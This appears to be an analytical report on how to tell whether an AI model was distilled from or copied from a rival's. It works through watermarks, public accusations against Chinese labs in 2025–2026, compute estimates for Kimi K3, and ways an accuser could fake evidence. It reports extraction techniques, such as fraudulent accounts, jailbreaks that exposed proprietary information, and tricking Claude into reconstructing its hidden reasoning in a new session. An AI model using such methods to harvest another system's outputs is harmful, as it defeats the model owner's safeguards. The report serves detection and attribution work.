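A missing service mark also favors theft. At the detection rates that Chang and colleagues report, the easier version of the test would miss 21% of ordinary students and the harder one 55%. A student of a stolen model should almost always test as unmarked. Finding no mark is therefore about 4.8 times as likely if the teacher was stolen on the easier version, and about 1.8 times as likely on the harder one. The owner should not simply multiply this ratio by the one from its logs, because a rival that bought old or reworded text might leave neither queries nor a mark.

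A watermark trained into a model's weights can carry over to a student distilled from its outputs. te Lintelo and colleagues train three secretly chosen experts in a mixture-of-experts model to favor a set of "green" tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, finds where those experts would have been active, and counts the green tokens that follow. To test whether the mark would show up in a student of a stolen model, they had two marked models write 40,000 texts each and trained a Llama 3-8B student on each set. The test flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. Out of 20 texts, an owner should expect about 16 flags from such a student and fewer than one from a control. Detection on the marked teachers' own texts fell to 35% and 57% when another model paraphrased them.

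The mark shows that a student learned from the marked model, but not that anyone stole that model. If the owner's public service runs the same weights, its answers will pass on the same mark. It might be possible to tell the two cases apart because a thief has the model's full probabilities, which customers don't get. The forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes a pattern trained into a 7-billion-weight teacher. The pattern was clear in a student that learned from the teacher's probabilities, but a student that learned from text had p-values of 0.012 and 0.035, which missed the post's threshold. If larger experiments confirmed this difference, a strong match would point to the kind of access a thief has.

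A cleaner method would be to give each version of a model its own mark, including versions the company never releases. If a rival's student model carried the mark of an unreleased version, neither a reseller nor a collection of customer conversations could explain it. The owner would still have to rule out a leak of text its staff had generated with that version, because a thief who took that text could train the same student without having the weights.

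## What have the accusations of 2025 and 2026 rested on?

Since January 2025, American AI companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of copying frontier models, relying mainly on records of who sent questions to whose service. The tests described so far have played almost no part in the best-known accusations. Such records can be good evidence of distillation, but outsiders can't check them because the accusers have published only descriptions and totals.

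| Date | Accuser | Accused | Basis offered in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A White House adviser, while OpenAI investigated | DeepSeek | A statement that evidence existed |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek and others | Suspicious activity, described in outline |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Account records, summarized with counts |
| April 2026 | White House | Unnamed entities, mainly in China | Unspecified information |
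| July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | None for the claim about Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Detailed findings, with the sources not shown |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven companies | Account records and the content of requests |

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it said it had matched the most famous chatbots with a fraction of their computing power and cost. Unnamed sources then alleged that it had distilled OpenAI's o1 without permission, according to Quanta Magazine. KSL NewsRadio's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported on January 29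 that OpenAI was still looking into the matter.

In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create R1. A year later Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, repeated this finding to the same committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. He added that V3, the model R1 was built on, often called itself ChatGPT, which he took as a sign of large-scale distillation. This is weak evidence, because models often name the wrong maker, as described earlier.

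Mahmood also argued that independent work was highly unlikely to produce such a steady gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. But a developer that learns from its rivals' published research, or that always has fewer chips, may also stay about the same distance behind.

In a memo to the House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). By Mahmood's account, OpenAI also reported suspicious behavior by several large Chinese developers and some university labs, and attacks from Russia. Some of these groups were using OpenAI's models to write answers, filter training data and stand in for human feedback.

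DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. DeepSeek's own disclosures don't settle whether it distilled US models. It has acknowledged using synthetic data, but a developer can generate such data with its own models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek had not fully explained where it got the data that turned V3 into R1.

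### What Anthropic saw in its traffic

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic described several ways it had linked the accounts to the companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the lab. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. None of this evidence depends on whether the rivals' models resemble Claude.

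The case against MiniMax also rested on timing. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch would be weak evidence by itself, because ordinary customers also move quickly to a better model, but it is stronger alongside accounts already tied to MiniMax and repetitive requests aimed at a few skills.

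If the attributions are right, the logs show that these companies collected Claude's answers, but they can't directly show that a company trained a particular model on them or how much that model gained. A small number of exchanges doesn't establish that the gain was small. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but Rawat and colleagues could detect a teacher's influence on small models trained on about 1,000 answers.

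In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training. A model that learned from Claude's grades but not its prose might write nothing like Claude. The tests for distillation described in the previous section look for traces of a teacher's text, so they could miss such a model.

Anthropic also had a policy interest. It supports American export controls on chips, and argued in the same post that distillation had made those controls look less effective than they were. This interest is a reason to want independent confirmation of Anthropic's counts, though it does not make them wrong.

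### The White House memo

The government's first broad accusation was less specific and, as Defense One noted, named no company. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by entities based mainly in China. He described proxy accounts that hid users' identities and jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

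Asia Times quoted Kratsios as conceding that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". An intact copy of stolen weights would perform the same as the original, so he was not describing theft of the model itself.

The next day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the charge "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

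### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Anyone can download its 2.8 trillion weights, and it attracted attention for its coding and reasoning. On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at American models, including Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3.

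Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called Moonshot's alleged distillation of Fable a "heist". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers objected. They saw no public justification for the claim, and they argued that distillation would not be theft of intellectual property even if it had happened, because no one holds copyright in a model's output. This legal objection does not address whether Moonshot trained on Fable's answers.

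The dispute over the facts was mostly about dates. Moonshot employee Randy Xian wrote sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between July 1, when he said Fable became public, and K3's launch. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, also objected that the timelines did not match. Other researchers thought Moonshot could have used Fable, according to Chow.

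Xian's count is too short if it is meant to cover all possible access, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before K3's release. But 37 days is still very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so Fable can't plausibly explain most of what K3 can do.

But a developer doesn't need a teacher model from the start. It can train a model for months on other data, then fine-tune it on the teacher's answers shortly before release, and the fine-tuning might take only a few weeks. The dates are a strong objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but only a weak one to the claim that it used some of Fable's answers to train K3. They don't count against distillation from older Claude models, which had been available for longer.

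Outsiders could examine the narrower claim by using Rawat and colleagues' method on the public weights of K3 and an earlier Kimi model to measure whether K3 had become unusually good at predicting Fable's answers. A weak result would not clear Moonshot, because Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and the method did poorly when it had only final answers. The earlier Kimi model might also have learned from Claude, which would make K3's improvement look smaller.

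China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "stigmatizing Chinese companies" and imposing sanctions on fabricated grounds. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this as Beijing's first direct response to the K3 accusation. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the argument that distillation is common would be just as useful as a defense if the denial were false.

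### The advisory of September 8

The next accusation came from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

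The agencies listed the models each company had targeted. Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The list for DeepSeek included four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Grok 4. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that StepFun took reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026, and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

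Such detail makes it easier to check an accusation against known dates. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, months after the first versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so DeepSeek can't have trained those versions on Grok 4's outputs, though it could have used them for later ones such as V3.1. The detail isn't enough to verify the central claim, because neither CyberScoop nor The Next Web describes any logs or sample exchanges released by the agencies.

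The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' earlier claims. Anthropic wrote in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so some of the agencies' findings may come from the same logs. The agencies' claims about StepFun and about Gemini and Grok must have another source, perhaps other American labs or their own intelligence.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry again described distillation as "a common practice" and threatened countermeasures. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's AI progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

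### Anthropic's second set of counts

In the same week, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies, five of which were also on the agencies' list. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
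| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no new totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax did this to collect its customers' exchanges with those models.

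The totals include many exchanges that did not provide answers for a student model to imitate. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning text it had already collected. The attribution is also less clear than the table suggests, because rivals share resellers. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The content of the requests is more revealing than their number. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Claude returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, which lets the service look that reasoning up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved this reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. An ordinary customer would have little reason to do this thousands of times,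 so the pattern is good evidence of an attempt to collect training data.

Some companies also used Claude to help build the systems that distilled it. SenseTime had it write the distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, which may be how Anthropic learned about transcripts that SenseTime had bought elsewhere. Such requests can link harvested answers to a model's training much more directly than a count of those answers can. Anthropic said Alibaba had used its transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but did not publish the evidence others would need to confirm this.

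Anthropic's account does not confirm the claim about Fable and K3. Anthropic describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and says the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes in detail was by Z.ai, which gave up on extracting the model's hacking skills because of its safeguards. Moonshot may still have used Fable through accounts that Anthropic did not describe or through another company's platform. For now, the public case that it did rests on the word of Kratsios and the three agencies. The broader claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers in the weeks before it released K3 has more published support.

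### When a Kimi customer gets Claude

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of routing Kimi customers' requests to Claude. It said Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot showed Claude's replies to customers who thought they were using Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

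The evidence again came from the requests, which contained material that Moonshot would hardly have invented for a distillation campaign. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records on one person. An engineer at a large state-owned company had exposed internal code and working passwords. This supports the claim that real customers wrote the requests, but it does not by itself show that they received Claude's answers, because a company could answer with its own model and send the request to Claude separately. Xiaomi allegedly did something similar by replaying its users' saved sessions through Claude without using the replies to serve them.

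Anthropic did not explain how it distinguished the two practices. One possible way is to examine long conversations. A chatbot service normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so if Claude's previous reply appears in the next request and the user is responding to it, the user must have seen it.

While a service is routing requests to the owner's model, it looks like a perfect copy because that model writes the replies. A test with even a very small p-value would then correctly identify the model that wrote them, but it would not show who has the model's weights.

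A service that forwards only some of its requests to the owner's model can look like it is running a damaged copy. If it forwards one request in ten at random and the owner sends it 20 secret prompts, about two will return the planned answers. A stolen model that had lost 90% of its planted marks would give about the same result. The owner can use its traffic records to tell the two cases apart.

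Rivals may not choose at random which requests to relay, however. DeepSeek allegedly looked for signs that a request came from an outside coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed some of those requests to Claude Opus. An examiner who used DeepSeek's own chat page might find no trace of Claude, while one who connected through a coding tool might conclude that DeepSeek was running a perfect copy of Opus.

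Public weights provide another check. An examiner can download Kimi K3, run it independently, and put the same questions to that copy and to Moonshot's service. If only the service answers like Claude, the published weights did not produce those answers, and the service must be running some other model or routing questions to one.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Beijing rejected the agencies' advisory that week, but its response was about distillation in general and did not address the details of routing.

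### Has anyone alleged stolen weights?

None of these accusers has alleged that a named Chinese model contains stolen weights. They have used words such as "stealing", "theft" and "heist" to describe collecting models' answers through accounts, resellers and relayed requests. Anthropic wrote that all the campaigns it found in 2026 had targeted publicly available models, and that it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

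Mahmood came closest to a broader charge when he told Congress, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier models' weights. But he treated this as a separate threat from distillation and did not connect it to any Chinese model. His main example of theft was the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets. Mahmood described the pages as information about how Google's AI data centers worked, not as model weights.

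Anthropic wouldn't need anyone's cooperation to investigate the more serious possibility, that an open model such as Kimi K3 was built from stolen Claude weights. It can download K3 and compare it with every version of Claude it has kept, using the weight tests described earlier. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have Claude's weights, so they can only compare public models with one another.

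Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced the result of such a comparison. They may never have made one, or they may have found no match and seen little reason to clear a rival of something nobody had publicly alleged. They may also have found a match and kept quiet to protect an investigation or avoid admitting a security breach.

Still, both companies have been willing to make the lesser accusation in public, and a weight match would be far more damaging to the rival, so their silence about one is mild evidence against copying. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an owner that had found a match would stay silent 40% of the time, and an owner that had found none, or had not looked, would stay silent 95% of the time. Silence would then be about 2.4 times as probable if there was no match, and starting odds of 1 to 100 that the model was a copy would fall to about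 1 to 240.

A thief also has good reason not to publish a stolen model's weights, because publishing them gives the owner the best available evidence. K3's open release therefore makes direct copying somewhat less likely. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the company keeps a stolen model on its own servers and uses it as a teacher.

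## Can too little computing power betray a stolen model?

Training a model to a given level of ability normally takes a certain amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). If a rival had far too little hardware, or too little time, to do that much computation, an owner could also argue that the rival must have got some of its model's ability from somewhere else.

People already reason this way about Chinese developers in general. About a week before Kimi K3 launched, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Early assessments put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8, though behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 might have got this close through copying, but SemiAnalysis might also have underestimated Moonshot's computing power or overestimated how much such a model needs.

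An examiner can compare a rival's chips with its model's size or ability, but comparing them with size gives a much more precise answer.

### From a model's size to chip-hours

The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that are active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the experts that handle the token, so it can be far smaller than the total number of weights.

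Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into chip-hours:

H = C / (P × u × 3600)

P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is its utilization, the share of that peak it achieves in practice. For Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, the estimate uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers and assumes a utilization of 15% to 35%.

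DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a well-known test case because many people doubted that it could have been so cheap. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800 hours for the main training run. The formula gives

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Dividing by the number of chip-seconds gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. That is at the top of the expected range, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Denain and Wu put the 8-bit peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilization measured against that peak is 23%. The table compares the reported figure with two invented ones.

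| Chip-hours claimed | Speed per chip | Share of 8-bit peak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.664 million (reported) | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 23% | Plausible |
| 1 million | 9.1 × 10¹⁴ | 60% | Doubtful |
| 300,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 201% | Impossible |

DeepSeek's figures therefore pass the check. It could have exposed an impossible claim, but it can't show where the model's ability came from. Training on a trillion tokens of ChatGPT's answers takes as much arithmetic as training on a trillion tokens of web text. A thief could also make up a training run with consistent figures.

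The check is more useful with independent information about the rival's chips. If training a model of a certain size would have taken 10 million chip-hours and the rival had access to only 1 million, the rival can't have trained it from scratch, unless it used fewer tokens than it claimed or more chips than anyone knew about. Clever methods or good data wouldn't explain the gap, because the formula already takes the number of tokens as given.

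### Why ability is a poor guide to compute

If the suspect model's weights are not public, the examiner doesn't know how many active weights it has or how many tokens it was trained on. The owner can only compare the computing power it used for its own model with what the rival seems to have had, and ask whether so much less computing power could have produced a similarly capable model.

Training methods improve quickly. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits new designs and training recipes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is the company's own figure, but outsiders can test parts of it. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 1.25 times from one published component, which lets each layer directly use the results of much earlier layers.

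A rival that arrives later benefits from such improvements. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that since 2023 the gap between American and Chinese models has ranged from 4 to 14 months. If methods improve 2.5-fold each year, a developer needs 1.4 times less compute to reach the same level 4 months later, and 2.9 times less after 14 months.

Counting the rival's chips is also difficult. Export records show where a chip went, but a developer can rent chips in another country. Hess (2026) points out in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law does not currently stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese firms. Developers also divide their chips differently between training and serving customers. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Chinese labs have much less compute than American ones but can devote a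 larger share of it to training, because AI adoption started later in China.

A developer can seem to have used too little computing power if the cost of training one model is compared with another developer's whole research budget, which includes failed runs and experiments. DeepSeek-V3's full training cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 900 times as much, but that total includes experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million went into the final runs of released models, and that covers several models.

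| Company | Computing spending on R&D | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A follower should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others which ideas work. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's higher share fits both this expectation and Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax distilled Claude on a large scale. That comes close to treating a company's computing budget as a sign of copying, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models.

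Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, adds compute that the simple formula leaves out. It also uses chips less efficiently, since the model spends much of its time writing answers. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text but give 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same amount of arithmetic could therefore take several times as many chip-hours as in ordinary training.

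The owner may also overestimate the rival's ability, because developers can tune models for popular benchmarks and test conditions can affect scores. Moonshot AI ran K3 at its maximum reasoning effort for every published result. On one programming benchmark, Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also conceded that users would notice a gap between K3 and the two leading American models.

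Finally, distillation can save compute, because a student model does not have to discover good answers by itself. This is the most awkward uncertainty for an accusation of theft, because the more compute distillation saves, the weaker a compute shortfall is as evidence that the rival had the weights.

### How large a shortfall would be evidence?

The owner can estimate the rival's shortfall by dividing the compute it spent on its whole development program by the compute the rival seems to have had. A ratio of 10 means the rival appears to have had a tenth as much compute as the owner used. The table shows how much of such a shortfall could arise without stolen weights. The last three ranges are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

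| Reason for the shortfall | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods 4 to 14 months later | 1.4 to 2.9 | Improvement of 2.5 times a year |
| Chips used more or less efficiently than the owner assumed | 0.65 to 1.5 | Utilization of 15% to 35% |
| Fewer experiments | 1 to 2.4 | Final-run shares of 9.6% and 22.6% |
| Undisclosed or rented chips | 1 to 4 | Assumed |
| Benchmark tuning | 1 to 2 | Assumed |
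| Distillation | 1 to 4 | Assumed |

Reinforcement learning has no row because the comparison covers each company's total compute, including that stage.

Multiplying all the upper limits gives more than 300, but a rival is unlikely to reach every limit at once. If the factors vary independently, an examiner can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The middle of the combined range is the product of the factors' midpoints, where each midpoint is √(low × high). The range then extends above and below that middle by a factor of

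exp(√Σw²), with w = ½ × ln(high / low) for each row

Without distillation, an honest rival could easily appear to have 3 to 25 times too little compute, based on a central estimate of 8.6 and a spread of a factor of 2.9 either way. With distillation, the range becomes roughly 5 to 60 times.

On these assumptions, a shortfall of less than 25 times is no reason for suspicion. A shortfall of between 25 and 60 times suggests that the rival either distilled another model or had more chips than the owner knew about. Beyond about 60 times, distillation becomes an unconvincing explanation too. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the rival could have had up to ten times as many chips as it appeared to, instead of four times, the lower threshold would rise from 25 to about 55.

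Even a 100-fold shortfall in compute would not establish theft, because the rival might have started from public weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model. An examiner who counted only Cursor's own chips would miss the compute Moonshot had already used. Similarly, Llama3-V's claimed training budget of less than $500 would buy only about 170 to 330 hours on one H800 at the prices Denain and Wu assume, but adding image skills to Meta's public Llama 3 could have been cheap.

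Hidden chips are harder to rule out. Suppose an owner considered a hidden cluster 20 times as likely as stolen weights before looking at the compute. Either one would explain a huge shortfall, so finding the shortfall would make both more likely but leave the ratio at about 20 to 1.

### How much compute did Kimi K3 need?

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The launch post does not say how many tokens Moonshot trained K3 on, but the figures for earlier Kimi models offer a guide. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to make K2.5, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

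The table estimates K3's compute for three possible token counts. It also shows how many Nvidia B300 chips could finish the run in 90 days, assuming a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and utilization between 35% and 15%.

| Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | B300 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 to 3,300 |
| 30.5 trillion, as for K2.5 in total | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2,800 to 6,500 |
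| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,600 to 10,700 |

These numbers leave out reinforcement learning, which was extensive. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which the model can attempt tasks) for training and evaluation. If each sandbox held one attempt, generating the attempts and training on them would add about 4% to the middle estimate at 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 45% at 200,000. Moonshot also trained nine specialized teacher models of its own and distilled them into K3, so signs of distillation in K3 would not by themselves point to an outside teacher.

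Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). Its president, Yutong Zhang, said the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, Fortune reported. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. The alleged hardware includes GB300 servers in Thailand. A GB300 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips of the B300 generation, so the middle estimate would require about 39 to 91 racks for 90 days.

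In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 B300 servers in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips each, the servers would have 256 chips. Even at 35% utilization, they would need about 500 days for the smallest run in the table, so this lease alone can't explain K3. But it shows how much one report could change an outside estimate of Moonshot's chips.

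The White House's accusations about chips weaken any argument that K3 must be a copy. If Moonshot had thousands of Blackwell chips, it had enough computing power to train a model of K3's size itself. On the middle estimate, K3's main run took 6.4 times as much compute as K2's. With Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to 16 times as much compute with K2's methods, which could explain a large improvement without any outside teacher. Moonshot could still have distilled Fable, as the White House claims.

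Anthropic could make a better comparison than outsiders, because it knows how much compute Opus 4.8 took. It would still need a reliable estimate of Moonshot's total computing power, including anything rented abroad.

### Predecessors and release dates

A frontier model would be more suspicious if it came from a company with no notable earlier models than if it followed a visible series. K3 follows such a series. Chen and colleagues trace its main attention mechanism to Kimi Linear, a set of smaller models that Moonshot trained to test the idea. K3 keeps Kimi Linear's ratio of three layers using the new mechanism to each layer using an older one.

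Other choices build on K2. K2 sent each token to 8 experts as a list of 7,168 numbers. K3 compresses the list to 3,584 numbers, which would let Moonshot send each token to 16 experts without increasing the traffic between chips. K3 also borrows openly from DeepSeek's published designs, including its methods for compressing attention and balancing work among experts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

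This history is fairly good evidence that K3 is not a lightly altered copy of Claude. A thief would normally keep the stolen model's design, because moving the weights into a different design would probably take a lot of further training. The history is much weaker evidence against distillation, since a developer can train any design on another model's answers. A missing history would also prove little, because a new company may keep its early models private or hire people who have built large models elsewhere.

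The release dates are also consistent with this conclusion. In March 2026, three months before Fable 5 came out, Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, gave a technical talk at an Nvidia conference. DIGITIMES reviewed the talk in *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) and concluded that K3 had taken months to design and train. To fit the middle estimate of K3's main run into the 37 days between Fable 5's launch and K3's, Moonshot would have needed 6,800 to 15,900 B300 chips, with no time left for reinforcement learning. Moonshot therefore almost certainly started the main run before Fable 5 was available.

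Release timing is less useful for detecting theft. A thief could fine-tune stolen finished weights and release the result within days, or wait a year to avoid suspicion. A thief who took an unreleased model could launch it before the owner did.

### Tokenizer, price and speed

K3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, the same size as K2's. This is consistent with Moonshot having developed K3 from its own earlier work, though two different vocabularies can be the same size. An altered copy would usually keep the owner's tokenizer, because replacing it means retraining the embeddings, which took billions of tokens in Zhang and Goldstein's trial on a small Qwen model, described earlier. That still takes far less computing power than training a new model, so a different tokenizer makes copying less likely but does not rule it out.

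A low price might mean that a company avoided the cost of training, or that it is selling at a loss to attract customers. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input to K3 and $15 per million tokens of output, which does not suggest that it avoided that cost. On July 30, three days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, no other host on the marketplace OpenRouter charged less, according to Chen and colleagues. Those hosts had not paid to train K3, so we can infer little about the cost of training from its price.

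Speed can sometimes rule out an exact copy. To write each token, a chip must read the model's active weights from memory. At 4 bits per weight, K3's 104 billion active weights take up 52 gigabytes, and a B300 chip can read about 8,000 gigabytes per second. One chip could therefore write at most about 150 tokens per second for a single user, and eight chips working together about 1,200. A suspect model that answered much faster than the owner's model could on any available hardware would be unlikely to be running the same weights unaltered. But a thief could speed up a copy by quantizing or pruning it, or by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once.

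## What proof could settle a disputed accusation?

Chips, release dates and prices can raise or lower suspicion, but the files most likely to settle a dispute are secret at both companies. To prove copying by comparing weights, the owner must let an outsider read its own weights, which are its most valuable file. The training-order test keeps the weights private but reveals part of the training data and its order. An innocent rival's best defense is also to disclose its own weights, data and training logs. Each side also has reason to distrust the other's evidence, because an accuser can rig a test and a thief can forge a training record.

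### How an accuser could cheat

The simplest fraud, which works against any open model, is for the accuser to download the rival's weights, alter them slightly, and present the result as a private model that the rival must have stolen. A weight test would find a match because the models are related, but it can't show which came first. The accuser could also cheat on the training-order test by measuring how well the suspect model predicts a set of passages, then writing a false log that puts the best-predicted ones last.

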